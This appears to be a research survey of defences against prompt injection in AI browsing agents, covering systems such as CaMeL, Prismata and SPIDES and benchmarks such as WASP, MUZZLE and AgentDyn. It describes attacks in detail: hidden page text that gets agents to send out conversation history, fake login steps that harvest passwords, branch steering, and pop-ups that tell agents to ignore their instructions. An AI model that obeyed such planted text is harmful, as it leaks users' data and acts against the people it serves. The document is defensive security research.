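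In the kettle errand, SOPGuard would show the user an approval pop-up before the agent typed Shop A's price into the email. If the hostile review contained an instruction to email a stranger, SOPGuard would also show a pop-up before the agent typed the stranger's address. But the pop-up identifies text by its origin, so both would show data moving from Shop A to the webmail, and a user who had just approved the price might approve the address too. Copying the user's private emails into the message wouldn't trigger a pop-up, because the text would stay within the webmail.

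### Mozilla's Tabstack

Mozilla's Tabstack is an online service that lets developers send an agent to browse the web. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes an attack that Brave's researchers reported to Mozilla on 13 May 2026. They asked the agent to summarize a page that contained invisible instructions. The agent opened a form on another site, typed in the conversation history and submitted it to the researchers' server.

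The agent's written reasoning shows no sign of a conflict with the user's request. The agent interpreted the hidden text as directions to a second page that it needed for the summary. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* concludes that the model took the instructions for "a legitimate workflow continuation". A defence that relied on the model noticing something wrong would have failed here.

By 1 June, Mozilla had changed what the agent can do with forms, and Brave confirmed that the fix worked. The agent can still fill in search boxes, date pickers and similar controls, but it needs approval to fill in free text or sensitive fields, or to submit a form containing data that it entered there. Searches can only go to the same host as the current page. These checks depend on the type of field and where the data would go, so the software doesn't have to recognize an attack.

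The rule about hosts stops a form on an honest site from sending a search to an attacker's site. But in Brave's attack the agent had already moved to the attacker's site, where a form that submits to the same host would deliver the data to the attacker. If the attacker disguised the text field as a search box, the form would seem to meet both conditions. Mozilla says such a disguise can't get data to an attacker's domain, but doesn't explain what happens when the agent is already on that domain. Mozilla also describes no similar limit on opening web addresses, which can contain stolen data.

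Some customers need an agent that fills in forms on other sites. Mozilla lets them list trusted hosts, and lifts the restrictions only if the current page and every destination of the form are on the list. A starting address supplied by the customer counts as permission for the agent to use that site, but an address the agent chooses doesn't, because a page may have influenced the choice. Customers can also turn the protection off completely. When the software blocks an action, it shows the customer a message explaining how to change the settings. It hides the message from the model so that a hostile page can't use the agent to persuade the customer to turn off the protection.

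Mozilla also now removes old page text from the conversation history after a turn, which reduces residual exposure.

### Harm on permitted sites

An attacker who can't send the agent to a forbidden site may still misuse a permitted one. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025) records a discussion of this problem among browser developers and other web specialists. One participant proposed an "outer envelope" that fixes which sites an agent can act on for a given request, and an "inner envelope" of further checks on the actions that remain. Another asked what would stop a shop from using prompt injection to sell the user a slightly overpriced product. For example, a $50 spending limit would not stop an agent from paying $49 for a kettle that costs $35 elsewhere.

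The first participant replied that this is less frightening than a shop that can read the user's email. That is true of a single purchase, but the other participant pointed out that many users share the same agent, while human shoppers differ in what persuades them. A sales trick that works on the agent once could therefore work on very many customers. If a shop earned an extra $14 from each of 100,000 agents, it would make $1.4 million without exceeding any customer's spending limit.

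Data can also leave through a permitted service. Trail of Bits had an agent add stolen data to a Google search containing very unusual words. An attacker can watch for such searches with Search Console, Google's tool for website owners. The agent sends its request only to Google, so a policy that permits Google searches would permit the leak. Similarly, if CELLMATE allows comments on GitLab, it doesn't check whether they contain a password.

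A website can ask for confirmation before a risky action, but an agent can click the button itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) examines pages where a user grants another program access to an account, and reports that planted text makes browser agents approve access that the user never mentioned in the task. It proposes that the website's server compare the requested access with the task before granting it. This requires no change to the agent's model, but the server needs a reliable description of the task.

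More precise policies would prevent some of this harm. In the kettle errand, a policy could permit one email to one recipient. But the user asked the agent to write to "my sister", so the request doesn't contain an address to put in the policy. If the agent looked up the address, it could be misled into supplying the attacker's. The user would have to enter the sister's address before the agent started, which makes the agent somewhat less convenient.

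### Hostile text that is still in the context

CELLMATE doesn't track whether text from a page influenced a request, and Meng and colleagues leave that problem to other defences. In the errand, the hostile review could therefore still influence the email to the sister. CELLMATE sets the policies for the whole task at the start, so the agent already has permission to send email while it reads the shops' pages.

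One participant in the W3C discussion suggested asking the user for access to a site such as Gmail at the start of a task or a single step, and keeping the agent logged out everywhere else. In the errand, granting access for a single step would keep the agent out of the mailbox until step 4. But the review would still be in its context then, so the agent would also need a fresh context for that step.

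In a long task, limiting requests has one advantage over training a model to resist injection. The model may follow planted instructions each time it rereads them, but CELLMATE blocks a prohibited request as reliably at step 40 as at step 2.

Longer tasks also tend to need more permissions. If an agent reads ten sites and may post publicly on one of them, planted text from any of the ten could influence the post. An eleventh site would add another source of hostile text and perhaps another place to send the user's data.

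## Untrusted Content Masking, Prismata and SPIDES

CELLMATE blocks harmful requests but leaves hostile text in the agent's context. Three systems from 2026, Untrusted Content Masking, Prismata and SPIDES, also control which parts of a page reach the model that chooses actions. All three adapt an idea first developed for assistants that use email and files.

### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant's work, as Phalanx does, between a privileged model with tools and a quarantined model without them. The privileged model takes the user's request, and the quarantined model reads untrusted text such as emails and web pages. An ordinary program called the controller passes work between them and stores untrusted text in named variables.

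Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarize $VAR1. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and, at the privileged model's request, displays it to the user. The privileged model receives only the variables' names. The quarantined model can send the privileged model an answer directly only if the controller can check it, such as one chosen from a fixed list of categories.

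*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives an example of a gap that Google DeepMind's researchers found in this pattern. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows the plan the user wanted, but sends the document to the attacker because the address is false.

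CaMeL, the researchers' own design, closes this gap by tracking where values come from. Its privileged model writes the whole plan in advance as a program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter records which variables came from which others as it runs the program, so an address extracted from an untrusted email is also untrusted. Tags that record where data came from and who may read it are called information-flow labels. Someone has to write and maintain policies that use these labels. For example, a policy can let the program read any email and send email to trusted recipients, but make it ask the user about any other recipient.

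### Why this is harder on a web page

CaMeL's planner can decide to send an email without seeing the inbox, because the tool's name and inputs describe what it does. The effect of a click depends on the page, so a web agent has to look at the page before it can plan, and the page mixes the site's buttons with strangers' text. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "web entanglement problem". A defence has to separate the site's structure from the strangers' text, but that text may also mislead a model used to separate them.

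*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL-NOVA, a system whose planner never sees the screen. The planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects. While the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. A second check compares that description with what the planner predicted, such as a cookie notice, and the interpreter chooses the matching branch. Plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

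On the OSWorld benchmark of desktop and browser tasks, the design retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counted as completed if any of five plans succeeded. With a single plan, it retained 28%.

Planted text can't add a step to such a plan, but it can influence which branch the interpreter takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

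Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tested this on a larger scale. Of 74 attacks, 65 succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA and 67 against an ordinary agent that reads everything. Their system, COBRA, gives each branch a separate list of sites it can contact. If the user has approved a description of a site's operations, COBRA also limits what the branch can do there, using a modified version of CELLMATE's request checks. A branch's permissions expire when the program moves to another branch.

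COBRA stopped every attack in the benchmark and retained 97% task completion when there was no attack. But it doesn't check whether the observation used to select a branch was true, or count how often the agent repeats a permitted request. An attacker could still achieve a goal that falls within one branch's limits.

### Hiding strangers' text

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide the parts of a page that strangers wrote while showing the agent the rest. The site's owner marks every element whose content they can't vouch for, such as reviews, comments and usernames. The researchers did this by hand for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, and needed 15 to 30 rules per site. A script replaces each marked element with a placeholder such as "id: merchant-name:3". The agent still sees the page's layout and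 can click placeholders that serve as links or buttons.

To learn something from a hidden element, the agent sends a question to a quarantined model and specifies the type of answer. The answer can be yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from at most ten options. If the quarantined model returns anything else, the agent doesn't receive it. This is stricter than AgentSys, which would accept a sentence in a price field. The agent can ask at most five questions about each element, which makes it hard to extract hidden text one letter at a time.

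If all labels are correct, planted text in a hidden element never enters the agent's context, so the agent can't reread it at later steps. In the kettle errand, the agent could note Shop A's price and go on to the webmail without receiving the hostile review. This protection doesn't weaken as the task gets longer, because it doesn't depend on the agent resisting the planted text.

The guarantee assumes that each site's owner is honest, since a hostile site could mark its own text as trusted. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using masking on a list of trusted sites and weaker defences elsewhere. Iqbal objects that even an honest owner can't label everything, because third-party scripts add and change elements while the page is open, and the owner doesn't always know what those scripts write.

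If an owner provides no labels, a language model can propose them. The model sees the page's structure but nothing an attacker wrote, because all the text is first replaced with a note of its length. Of the types of untrusted element identified by hand, the model missed none on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10.5% on GitLab. Automatic labels reduce an agent's exposure, but they don't provide the guarantee.

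The researchers tested masking on ten websites they built, with 100 tasks and three models. Agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, and the median cost rose by between 5% and 84%. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less clutter to look through. On a working copy of GitLab, agents could not complete four of 41 kinds of task because the answer was free text, such as a contributor's name. They could complete these tasks when the quarantined model could return text that the user had approved.

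For the security test, Nikolić and colleagues strengthened the attacks in the WASP benchmark because the originals no longer worked on recent models. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4, 8% when the agent's instructions included a warning, and never with masking. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the one element that contained the attack, the rate with masking was 6%. The margins of error are 5 to 8 points, so a single wrong label may have cancelled most of masking's advantage over a warning.

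Masking also doesn't stop the quarantined model from giving false answers. For example, a user might ask the agent to invite Marko to the project "dotfiles". The agent can't read the project names, so it asks the quarantined model whether each one is "dotfiles" and stops at the first yes. If a malicious project name misleads the model into answering yes, the agent invites Marko to the wrong project. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all projects at once and treating two yeses as a sign of tampering.

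A false answer also stays in the context, and nothing marks it as coming from an untrusted source when the agent uses it 30 steps later.

### Labels without the owner's help

Prismata has language models derive the labels, so site owners don't have to, but it strictly limits what those models can read. It does this by using the way web pages nest elements. For example, a review is inside a list of reviews, which is inside the product page. A button's critical path is the chain of elements from the top of the page down to that button.

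For every button, link and form field, a model receives the user's task and the element's critical path, and determines whether the task needs that element. In an example from Villa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to order a bow tie from a shop where a hostile review contains an instruction to reset the user's password. The review is not on the critical path to the account settings, so the model evaluates the settings button without reading the review. Prismata then disables the button because buying a bow tie doesn't require it.

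A separate procedure covers buttons that have strangers' text on their critical path. The model works down from the top of the page and labels each element before seeing what is inside. No element can receive more trust than the one that contains it. If the model reaches a heading such as "Reviews" or a container named "review-card", it labels everything inside as users' content without reading it. Villa and colleagues call this Biba parsing, after a 1977 model of data integrity. Each button gets the lower of the permissions that the two procedures assign.

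Another model, which is given only the user's request, decides whether the task needs content from users, marketplace sellers or outside parties such as advertisers. Prismata deletes the kinds of content the task doesn't need. It leaves the kinds the task does need readable, but removes the identifiers the agent would use to click on them. Ordinary software enforces these limits and repeats the check at every step.

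Hostile text can influence a button's permissions only if it is on the critical path and nothing above it indicates that a stranger wrote it. Villa and colleagues checked 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on 5,664 real pages and found 94 such cases, or about 0.1%. Of these, 79 were ordinary links, which should do little harm on a well-built site.

The risk per page is higher than these percentages, because each page contains many pieces of content. If the other 15 cases were all on different pages, an agent that read 50 random pages from this collection would have about a 12% chance of encountering at least one. An attacker would still have to control that piece of text. Language models did the counting, so they may have missed some cases.

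The main test used three kinds of pop-up on WebArena, with an agent running GPT-5.4 mini. An attack succeeded if the agent interacted with the pop-up.

| Pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Task completion without Prismata | Task completion with Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
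| Falsely reports that the task is complete | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Orders the agent to ignore its instructions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |

When not under attack, the agent completed about one-ninth fewer tasks with Prismata than without it. Over 20 tasks, the cost of model calls rose from $1.11 to $1.62, and would have risen much more if Prismata had not reused labels from similar pages. The total time spent on model calls grew about two and a half times, although some of those calls run in parallel.

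Prismata could block these attacks easily because no task needed the pop-ups, so it could delete them. It can't delete the reviews if the user asks for the best-reviewed bow tie. The hostile review then enters the agent's context and stays there. Prismata can still disable irrelevant buttons on every later page, and because the agent's history doesn't influence those decisions, this protection works as well at step 40 as at step 2. But Prismata doesn't restrict what the agent types into the fields it is allowed to use.

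Suppose the user in the kettle errand asks for the better-reviewed kettle instead of the cheaper one. The agent has to read the reviews, and later it needs the webmail's recipient box, message box and Send button. A hostile review could make the agent use only those three elements to send the user's private emails to a stranger. Villa and colleagues exclude attacks that, like this one, need no more permissions than the task itself. Their other test on an existing benchmark, WASP, provides little evidence about such cases, because only one of 42 attacks in the end-to-end runs succeeded even without Prismata.

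### Labels that follow the data

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) labels private data as well as untrusted text, and tracks both throughout a task. As with Untrusted Content Masking, site operators provide the labels. One label records whether the operator vouches for the content, and another lists who may receive it. A saved card number on a shop's page might be labelled as trusted and readable only by the user and the shop. The user keeps a list of sites whose labels SPIDES accepts, and has accounts only on those sites. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

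The agent's context has the same two labels. At the start of a task it is trusted and public, meaning that its contents may go to anyone. SPIDES hides an element behind a variable if showing it to the agent would make the context's labels stricter. If the context has integrity *I*<sub>ctx</sub> and permitted readers *R*<sub>ctx</sub>, it hides an element with labels *I* and *R* whenever

(*I*<sub>ctx</sub> = trusted and *I* = untrusted) or *R*<sub>ctx</sub> ⊄ *R*.

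The agent can send a variable to a quarantined model, whose answer becomes another variable, or it can ask to see the variable's contents. If it reads untrusted text, its whole context becomes untrusted. If it reads private data, the context's permitted readers shrink to those who may also read that data (*R*<sub>ctx</sub> ∩ *R*). These labels never loosen during the task and apply to everything the agent writes from then on, whereas Phalanx's labels cover only a tool's output.

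SPIDES checks each action against two rules. The trusted-action rule requires that nothing untrusted could have influenced the action. The permitted-flow rule requires that the receiving site be allowed to read everything the data could contain. Clicks, form submissions and page loads on trusted sites must satisfy the trusted-action rule, because they may use the user's account. Typing without submitting, and any action on an untrusted site, need to satisfy only one rule. SPIDES prompts the user about any action that fails its check, and always blocks tools that run arbitrary code.

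In one attack that Zverev and colleagues tested, a private message on a social network contains an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile.

| What the agent does | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opens its messages | Nothing untrusted is in the context | Allowed. The hostile message appears as a variable |
| Looks at the message | None, because looking sends nothing | The context becomes untrusted |
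| Types the recovery address into the profile's biography box | The social network may already read the address | Allowed by the permitted-flow rule |
| Clicks "Save changes" | The click uses the user's account, and the context is untrusted | Fails the trusted-action rule, so SPIDES asks the user |

Going from the messages to the profile page would also be a click or page load on a trusted site, so SPIDES would probably request the user's approval even earlier. SOPGuard did not request approval because the address never left the social network's origin, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SOPGuard also requests approval for harmless tasks. It did so in all 25 runs of a task comparing a product's price on two sites, while SPIDES needed no approval in 21 of 25.

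Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites with correct labels for every element, and wrote 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks for it. Fifty of the attacks contain instructions, and six contain false data that a task depends on. As soon as planted instructions reach the main model, the researchers replace its next actions with the attacker's, so the model has no chance to resist. The table gives averages over five repetitions, with Untrusted Content Masking shortened to UCM.

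| Model | Task completion: no defence | UCM | SPIDES | Attack success: no defence | UCM | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 67.5% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 6.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 42.9% | 77.1% | 95.0% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 48.9% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 58.2% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 56.1% | 82.1% | 92.5% | 6.1% | 0% |

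The only attacks that got past Untrusted Content Masking used false data, and between 43% and 63% of false-data attacks succeeded. Attacks succeeded less often against the undefended Opus models, probably because those agents stopped more often before they reached the hostile text. The lower rate isn't evidence that they resist injections, since the test rules out resistance. Anthropic's safety filters blocked some of their replies to files containing passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES hid those files from the main model, which helped Opus 5.5 complete more tasks with the defence than without it.

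SPIDES cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence. It also prompted the user for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers assumed that the user can always tell a safe request from a dangerous one, so the zeros in the table depend on perfect approvals as well as perfect labels. A real user who sees a request to click "Save changes" may not realize that the agent has just put a private address in the biography box.

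SPIDES treats any unlabeled element on a trusted site as trusted and public, so if an operator forgets to label a comment section, its contents go straight into the agent's context. SPIDES also identifies readers by site and can't always distinguish people who use the same one. An email to the user's sister and an email to a stranger both go to the webmail site, so the permitted-flow rule treats them the same way, and only the trusted-action rule on the Send button distinguishes them.

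### Errands across several sites

SPIDES can interrupt the kettle errand hardly at all or repeatedly, depending on the shops. If both shops are on the user's list, their prices are trusted and public, and the reviews stay hidden. The agent can compare the prices, open the webmail and write to the user's sister. If the webmail's operator vouches for the user's contact list, SPIDES does not need to ask the user anything.

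If the shops are not on the list, their prices are untrusted. The agent has to read both prices to choose the cheaper kettle, so its context is untrusted from then on. Opening the webmail, starting a message and sending it would each need the user's approval, even if no page contained an attack. SPIDES does account for the possibility that text from an earlier page could still influence the agent, but it does so by asking the user, so a longer errand requires more approvals.

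Untrusted Content Masking would require nothing from the user in this case, but it offers no guarantee on a shop whose owner may be hostile. Prismata, too, assumes that the sites themselves are harmless. It also doesn't track private data, so it can't prevent an agent from copying something from one site into a field the agent is allowed to use on another.

### When the user wants the agent to follow a page

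Some users want the agent to follow instructions on a page. If a bank's help page explains how to order a new card, all three systems can let the agent read and follow the steps, because the bank wrote them. This is harder when the instructions come from someone other than the site's owner, such as when a user tells the agent to do whatever Julia asks in her latest email.

A planner that never reads the email can't write a plan for carrying out Julia's requests. It could still have the quarantined model extract them and add them to a to-do list, since that only requires moving text. According to Foerster and colleagues, tasks in which untrusted data determines the sequence of actions are a fundamental limitation of designs such as CaMeL.

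With Untrusted Content Masking, the user can approve the email's text, and the agent then reads it like any other text. Nikolić and colleagues also suggest an untested mode in which the agent reads the hidden text but can't leave the page. Prismata would show the agent the email but has to decide which buttons the task needs, and "do what Julia asks" gives it almost no basis for that decision. If it enables too few buttons, the agent fails, and if it enables many, a forged email from Julia can get the agent to press any of them. Villa and colleagues leave to future work the tasks that need broad permissions for untrusted content.

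SPIDES lets the agent read the email, then asks the user to approve each later action on a trusted site. This works for an email with two requests, but a user who has to approve 30 clicks could do the job almost as quickly alone. A more specific instruction from the user would help with any of these systems. If the user asks the agent to add the dates in Julia's email to a calendar, Prismata can disable everything except the calendar, and a user of SPIDES knows to refuse a payment.

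## Tests of the defences, from fixed attacks to attackers that adapt

WARD, one of the page detectors, caught every attack in its developers' tests with planted verdicts, but another group's adaptive pop-ups got past it about nine times in ten. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack on the AgentDojo benchmark and none on a later benchmark. Much of the difference came from how the testers set up the tests.

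### What a tester has to decide

A tester has to decide what the attacker can change. AgentDojo plants text in the body of a personal website whose owner is harmless. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, object that an outsider usually can't edit that text, and that a defence can't tell whether it reflects the owner's wishes or an attacker's. On web pages, their own benchmark plants text only in an advertising banner, because an attacker could buy that space.

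The measured success rate of attacks depends on how success is defined and judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in agents, a language model judged that 19.6% of the attacks had compromised the agent, while a rule-based check put the figure at 15.4%. Two equally effective defences could therefore seem to differ if they were scored by different methods.

Interpreting a test also requires knowing the number of attempts and how often attacks fail without a defence. In the tests of adaptive pop-ups, Zhang and colleagues found that about one in six attacks on an undefended agent failed when the attack's goal required a sign-in or a permission. In most of these failures, the agent reached the attacker's page but did nothing there. The failure rate was exactly the same with three detectors that never raised an alarm, so without the undefended comparison, each detector would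 seem to have stopped about one attack in six.

A test also needs runs with no attack, to show how many tasks the agent can complete when nobody interferes.

### WASP and agents that start but don't finish

Earlier tests of web agents often gave the attacker too much power or covered only single steps. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) designed *WASP* to be more realistic. Its agents work on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, where an attacker can post text but can't change the site's own buttons. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), WASP has 37 ordinary tasks for measuring completion and 84 attack cases. Each case combines a user's task, an attacker's goal and a format for the planted text.

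WASP reports two success rates. As *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains, the intermediate rate counts runs in which the agent turns to the attacker's task at any point, while the end-to-end rate counts only those in which it completes that task. A language model judges the intermediate result from the agent's reasoning and actions, and a fixed rule determines the end-to-end result from the final state.

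Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted, which Evtimov and colleagues called "security by incompetence". Zhang and colleagues saw this when they tried older pop-up attacks on an agent running a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent tried to follow the attacker's instructions in 98.8% of runs. It succeeded in 59 of 63 runs when it only had to upload a file, but in one of 108 when it also had to delete or edit a file.

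More capable agents should lose this protection, but newer models did better on WASP because they stopped following its planted text. Nikolić and colleagues therefore strengthened the attacks, which then succeeded 17% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4. They regard this rate as a lower bound because better attacks could succeed more often.

Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models on widely used attack wordings. If so, a good score on an old benchmark partly reflects familiarity with its attacks. Newer or larger models aren't always safer on a fresh benchmark. In *INFUSE*, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

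### MUZZLE searches for attacks by itself

WASP uses attacks written by hand and planted in hand-picked places. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps. It runs in The Zoo, a closed network of simulated websites developed at Mozilla, and needs only a description of the agent, the user's task and the attacker's goals.

MUZZLE first runs the agent on the harmless task and records what the agent reads and does. It also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary task, to find out which steps achieve it on that site. A language model then ranks the page elements the agent read, favouring those that outsiders can write in and that have room for a long text.

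MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the best element and runs the user's task again to see where the placeholder appears in the agent's context. It can then test many wordings by swapping each one into the model request that contains the placeholder, without rerunning the whole task. If a wording changes the model's next step, MUZZLE plants it and runs the whole task. If the attack fails, MUZZLE checks whether the agent read the text. It rewords text that the agent read but ignored, and otherwise tries another element. One successful search took about 15 minutes.

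The attacker needs to watch the traffic between the agent and its model during this search, but can do this by running a copy of the agent on their own computer. They then need only an ordinary user account to plant the finished text.

Syros and colleagues report 44 successful attacks in 100 runs covering ten goals, where success means that the agent completed the attacker's goal. In 71 runs, the agent at least adopted the goal. The table shows the runs on a forum and on Gitea, a site for software projects, with 15 runs in each row.

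| Site | Agent | Model | Adopted the attacker's goal | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Browser Use | GPT-4o | 12 | 7 |
| Forum | Browser Use | GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Forum | Browser Use | Qwen3-VL-32B | 9 | 9 |
| Gitea | Browser Use | GPT-4o | 11 | 3 |
| Gitea | Agent-E | GPT-4o | 9 | 7 |

GPT-4o often abandoned the attacker's goal partway through, especially before an action it couldn't undo. With Browser Use, it also never managed to set up a webhook that would have sent the project's activity to the attacker, probably because the form was long and complicated. Both failures count as partial success for the attacker, but only the webhook failure is due to a lack of ability. A more capable agent would fill in the form, while a model that reconsiders before deleting an account might keep doing so as it improves.

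Agent-E did worse than Browser Use on Gitea because its planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded. Once planted text has misled the component that carries out the steps, the planner can't see what that component is doing. Keeping web pages away from a planner is therefore not enough, and each action also needs a check like the one Lee, Keum and colleagues added to BrowserOS.

The most reliable attack stole passwords by planting text that presented a fake login page as a verification step in the user's task. GPT-4o entered the user's name and password in four of five runs. The models hesitated when the planted text instead told them directly to reveal a password.

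MUZZLE also found attacks that moved from one site to another. In two of five runs, a reply to a classified advertisement made the agent log in to a separate database and delete a table of orders. In one of five, a comment on Gitea made it delete the user's forum account. In both cases, the agent wasn't already logged in to the second site, but used stored passwords to get in. These attacks took more searching than most, and the first success against the database came after two rounds of revision.

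To compare MUZZLE with WASP, Syros and colleagues took three goals and ran each ten times. MUZZLE's texts succeeded in 86.7% of runs and WASP's fixed template in 20%. They chose goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, so the 86.7% measures how reliably a discovered attack works again rather than how often a search succeeds. Still, the comparison shows how much a fixed template can understate the danger.

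None of the agents had defences designed to stop prompt injection, and their models are now old. Syros and colleagues also ran nine detectors on recorded pages containing MUZZLE's attack texts. One detector caught 32% of the attacks and flagged 5.5% of clean pages, while another caught 89.5% but flagged 98.2% of clean pages. The attacks weren't designed to evade any of these detectors.

### AgentDyn and the price of refusing all instructions

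A defence can score well on many benchmarks by making the agent ignore every instruction in outside text, but this breaks ordinary tasks on the real web. For example, a checkout page may show a notice that a one-time code has been emailed to the user, and the agent has to open the mailbox to continue.

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn around such cases. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 attack cases that pair these tasks with attackers' goals. Every task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party and requires the agent to change its plan. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require that. AgentDyn's tasks average 7.1 steps across about three applications, against 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo. The agents call tools for email, banking and web pages instead of clicking in a real browser, so the results apply only indirectly to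 browsing agents.

The table gives results for ten defences. All use GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, which is a model of its own.

| Defence | Method | Completion, no attack | Completion, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool call | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
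| ProtectAI | Detector | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Detector | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign | Model trained to ignore planted instructions | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the tools before the task starts | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Writes the whole plan in advance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Updates the agent's permissions during the task | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
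| DRIFT | Plans in advance, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

With the defences that have the lowest attack success, agents mostly complete very few tasks, and an agent that can't finish the user's task often can't finish the attacker's either. Tool Filter removes tools that seem unnecessary at the start but turn out to be essential, such as email, which the agent needs when a shop sends a code. Progent's mistakes accumulate over a long task until it has blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT has the best balance among the strict defences, keeping attack success below 1% while the agent still completes 30% of tasks.

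In AgentDyn's tests, Meta SecAlign compares well with the others partly because attacks on the model it was trained from, Llama 3.3 70B, succeeded only 11.9% of the time. The training lowered that rate by about three points and raised task completion without attacks from 10% to 55%. These results are stronger evidence of a gain in usefulness than of a gain in safety.

CaMeL's zeros should be interpreted with caution. Li and colleagues attribute them to its fixed plans, which can't adapt when a task changes partway through. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would need extensive policies written for each group of tasks. Writing those policies might improve CaMeL's results, but the problem with fixed plans would remain.

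The strictest defences stop even a better model from completing most tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks without a defence, 13.3% with PIGuard, and none with ProtectAI or Tool Filter.

AgentDyn is less informative about security. Its standard attack succeeded only 5.0% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that Li and colleagues adapted by hand succeeded 5.6% and 3.0% of the time, and they acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models. They also told every agent to finish its task without asking the user for confirmation. This keeps the runs comparable but removes a safeguard that most commercial browsing agents rely on.

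### Pop-ups rewritten for each defence

AgentDyn's attacks are mostly fixed. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues released AdaptiveVPI, which compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences. They put six kinds of pop-up on copies of ten websites. A pop-up might ask the agent to sign in again or pass a security check, and its button led to a download, a fake sign-in form or a page that asked for a permission.

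The researchers tested two agents, both running Qwen3-VL-8B. One received only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The adaptive attacker could change the pop-up's words and the background, but not the site or the harmful act. It kept the best version from up to ten rounds, and the researchers then ran that version three more times. The table shows how often the agent completed the harmful act, with the fixed attack's result first and the adaptive attack's second.

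| Defence | Method | Agent with page elements | Agent with screenshots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.3%, not tested | 92.0%, not tested |
| SnapGuard | Inspects the image and the words in it | 15.9%, 80.6% | 24.3%, 78.3% |
| DeAction | Compares each action with the user's request | 70.4%, 74.1% | 60.9%, 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Shows the agent examples of cautious reasoning | 90.9%, 95.2% | 36.9%, 69.8% |
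| WARD (larger version) | Detector | 87.0%, 92.0% | 91.5%, 96.1% |
| WASP's warning | Tells the agent to ignore planted instructions | 93.7%, 97.4% | 97.2%, 98.7% |

SnapGuard would be the clear winner in a test with fixed attacks, even though nearly all its alarms came from a check on image complexity that plain borders in the screenshots happened to trigger. The adaptive attacker could change the background's brightness, which probably helped it get past SnapGuard. DeAction's basis for blocking these attacks is sounder, since installing a browser extension has nothing to do with finding a cheap television. But DeAction also raised an alarm in 43 of 60 harmless runs on the agent with page elements.

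For most of the other defences, adaptation made little difference because the fixed attack already worked about nine times in ten. WARD and DeAction had stopped all the older, more explicit pop-ups on the agent with page elements. The new pop-ups hide their purpose, which was enough to defeat WARD without any adaptation.

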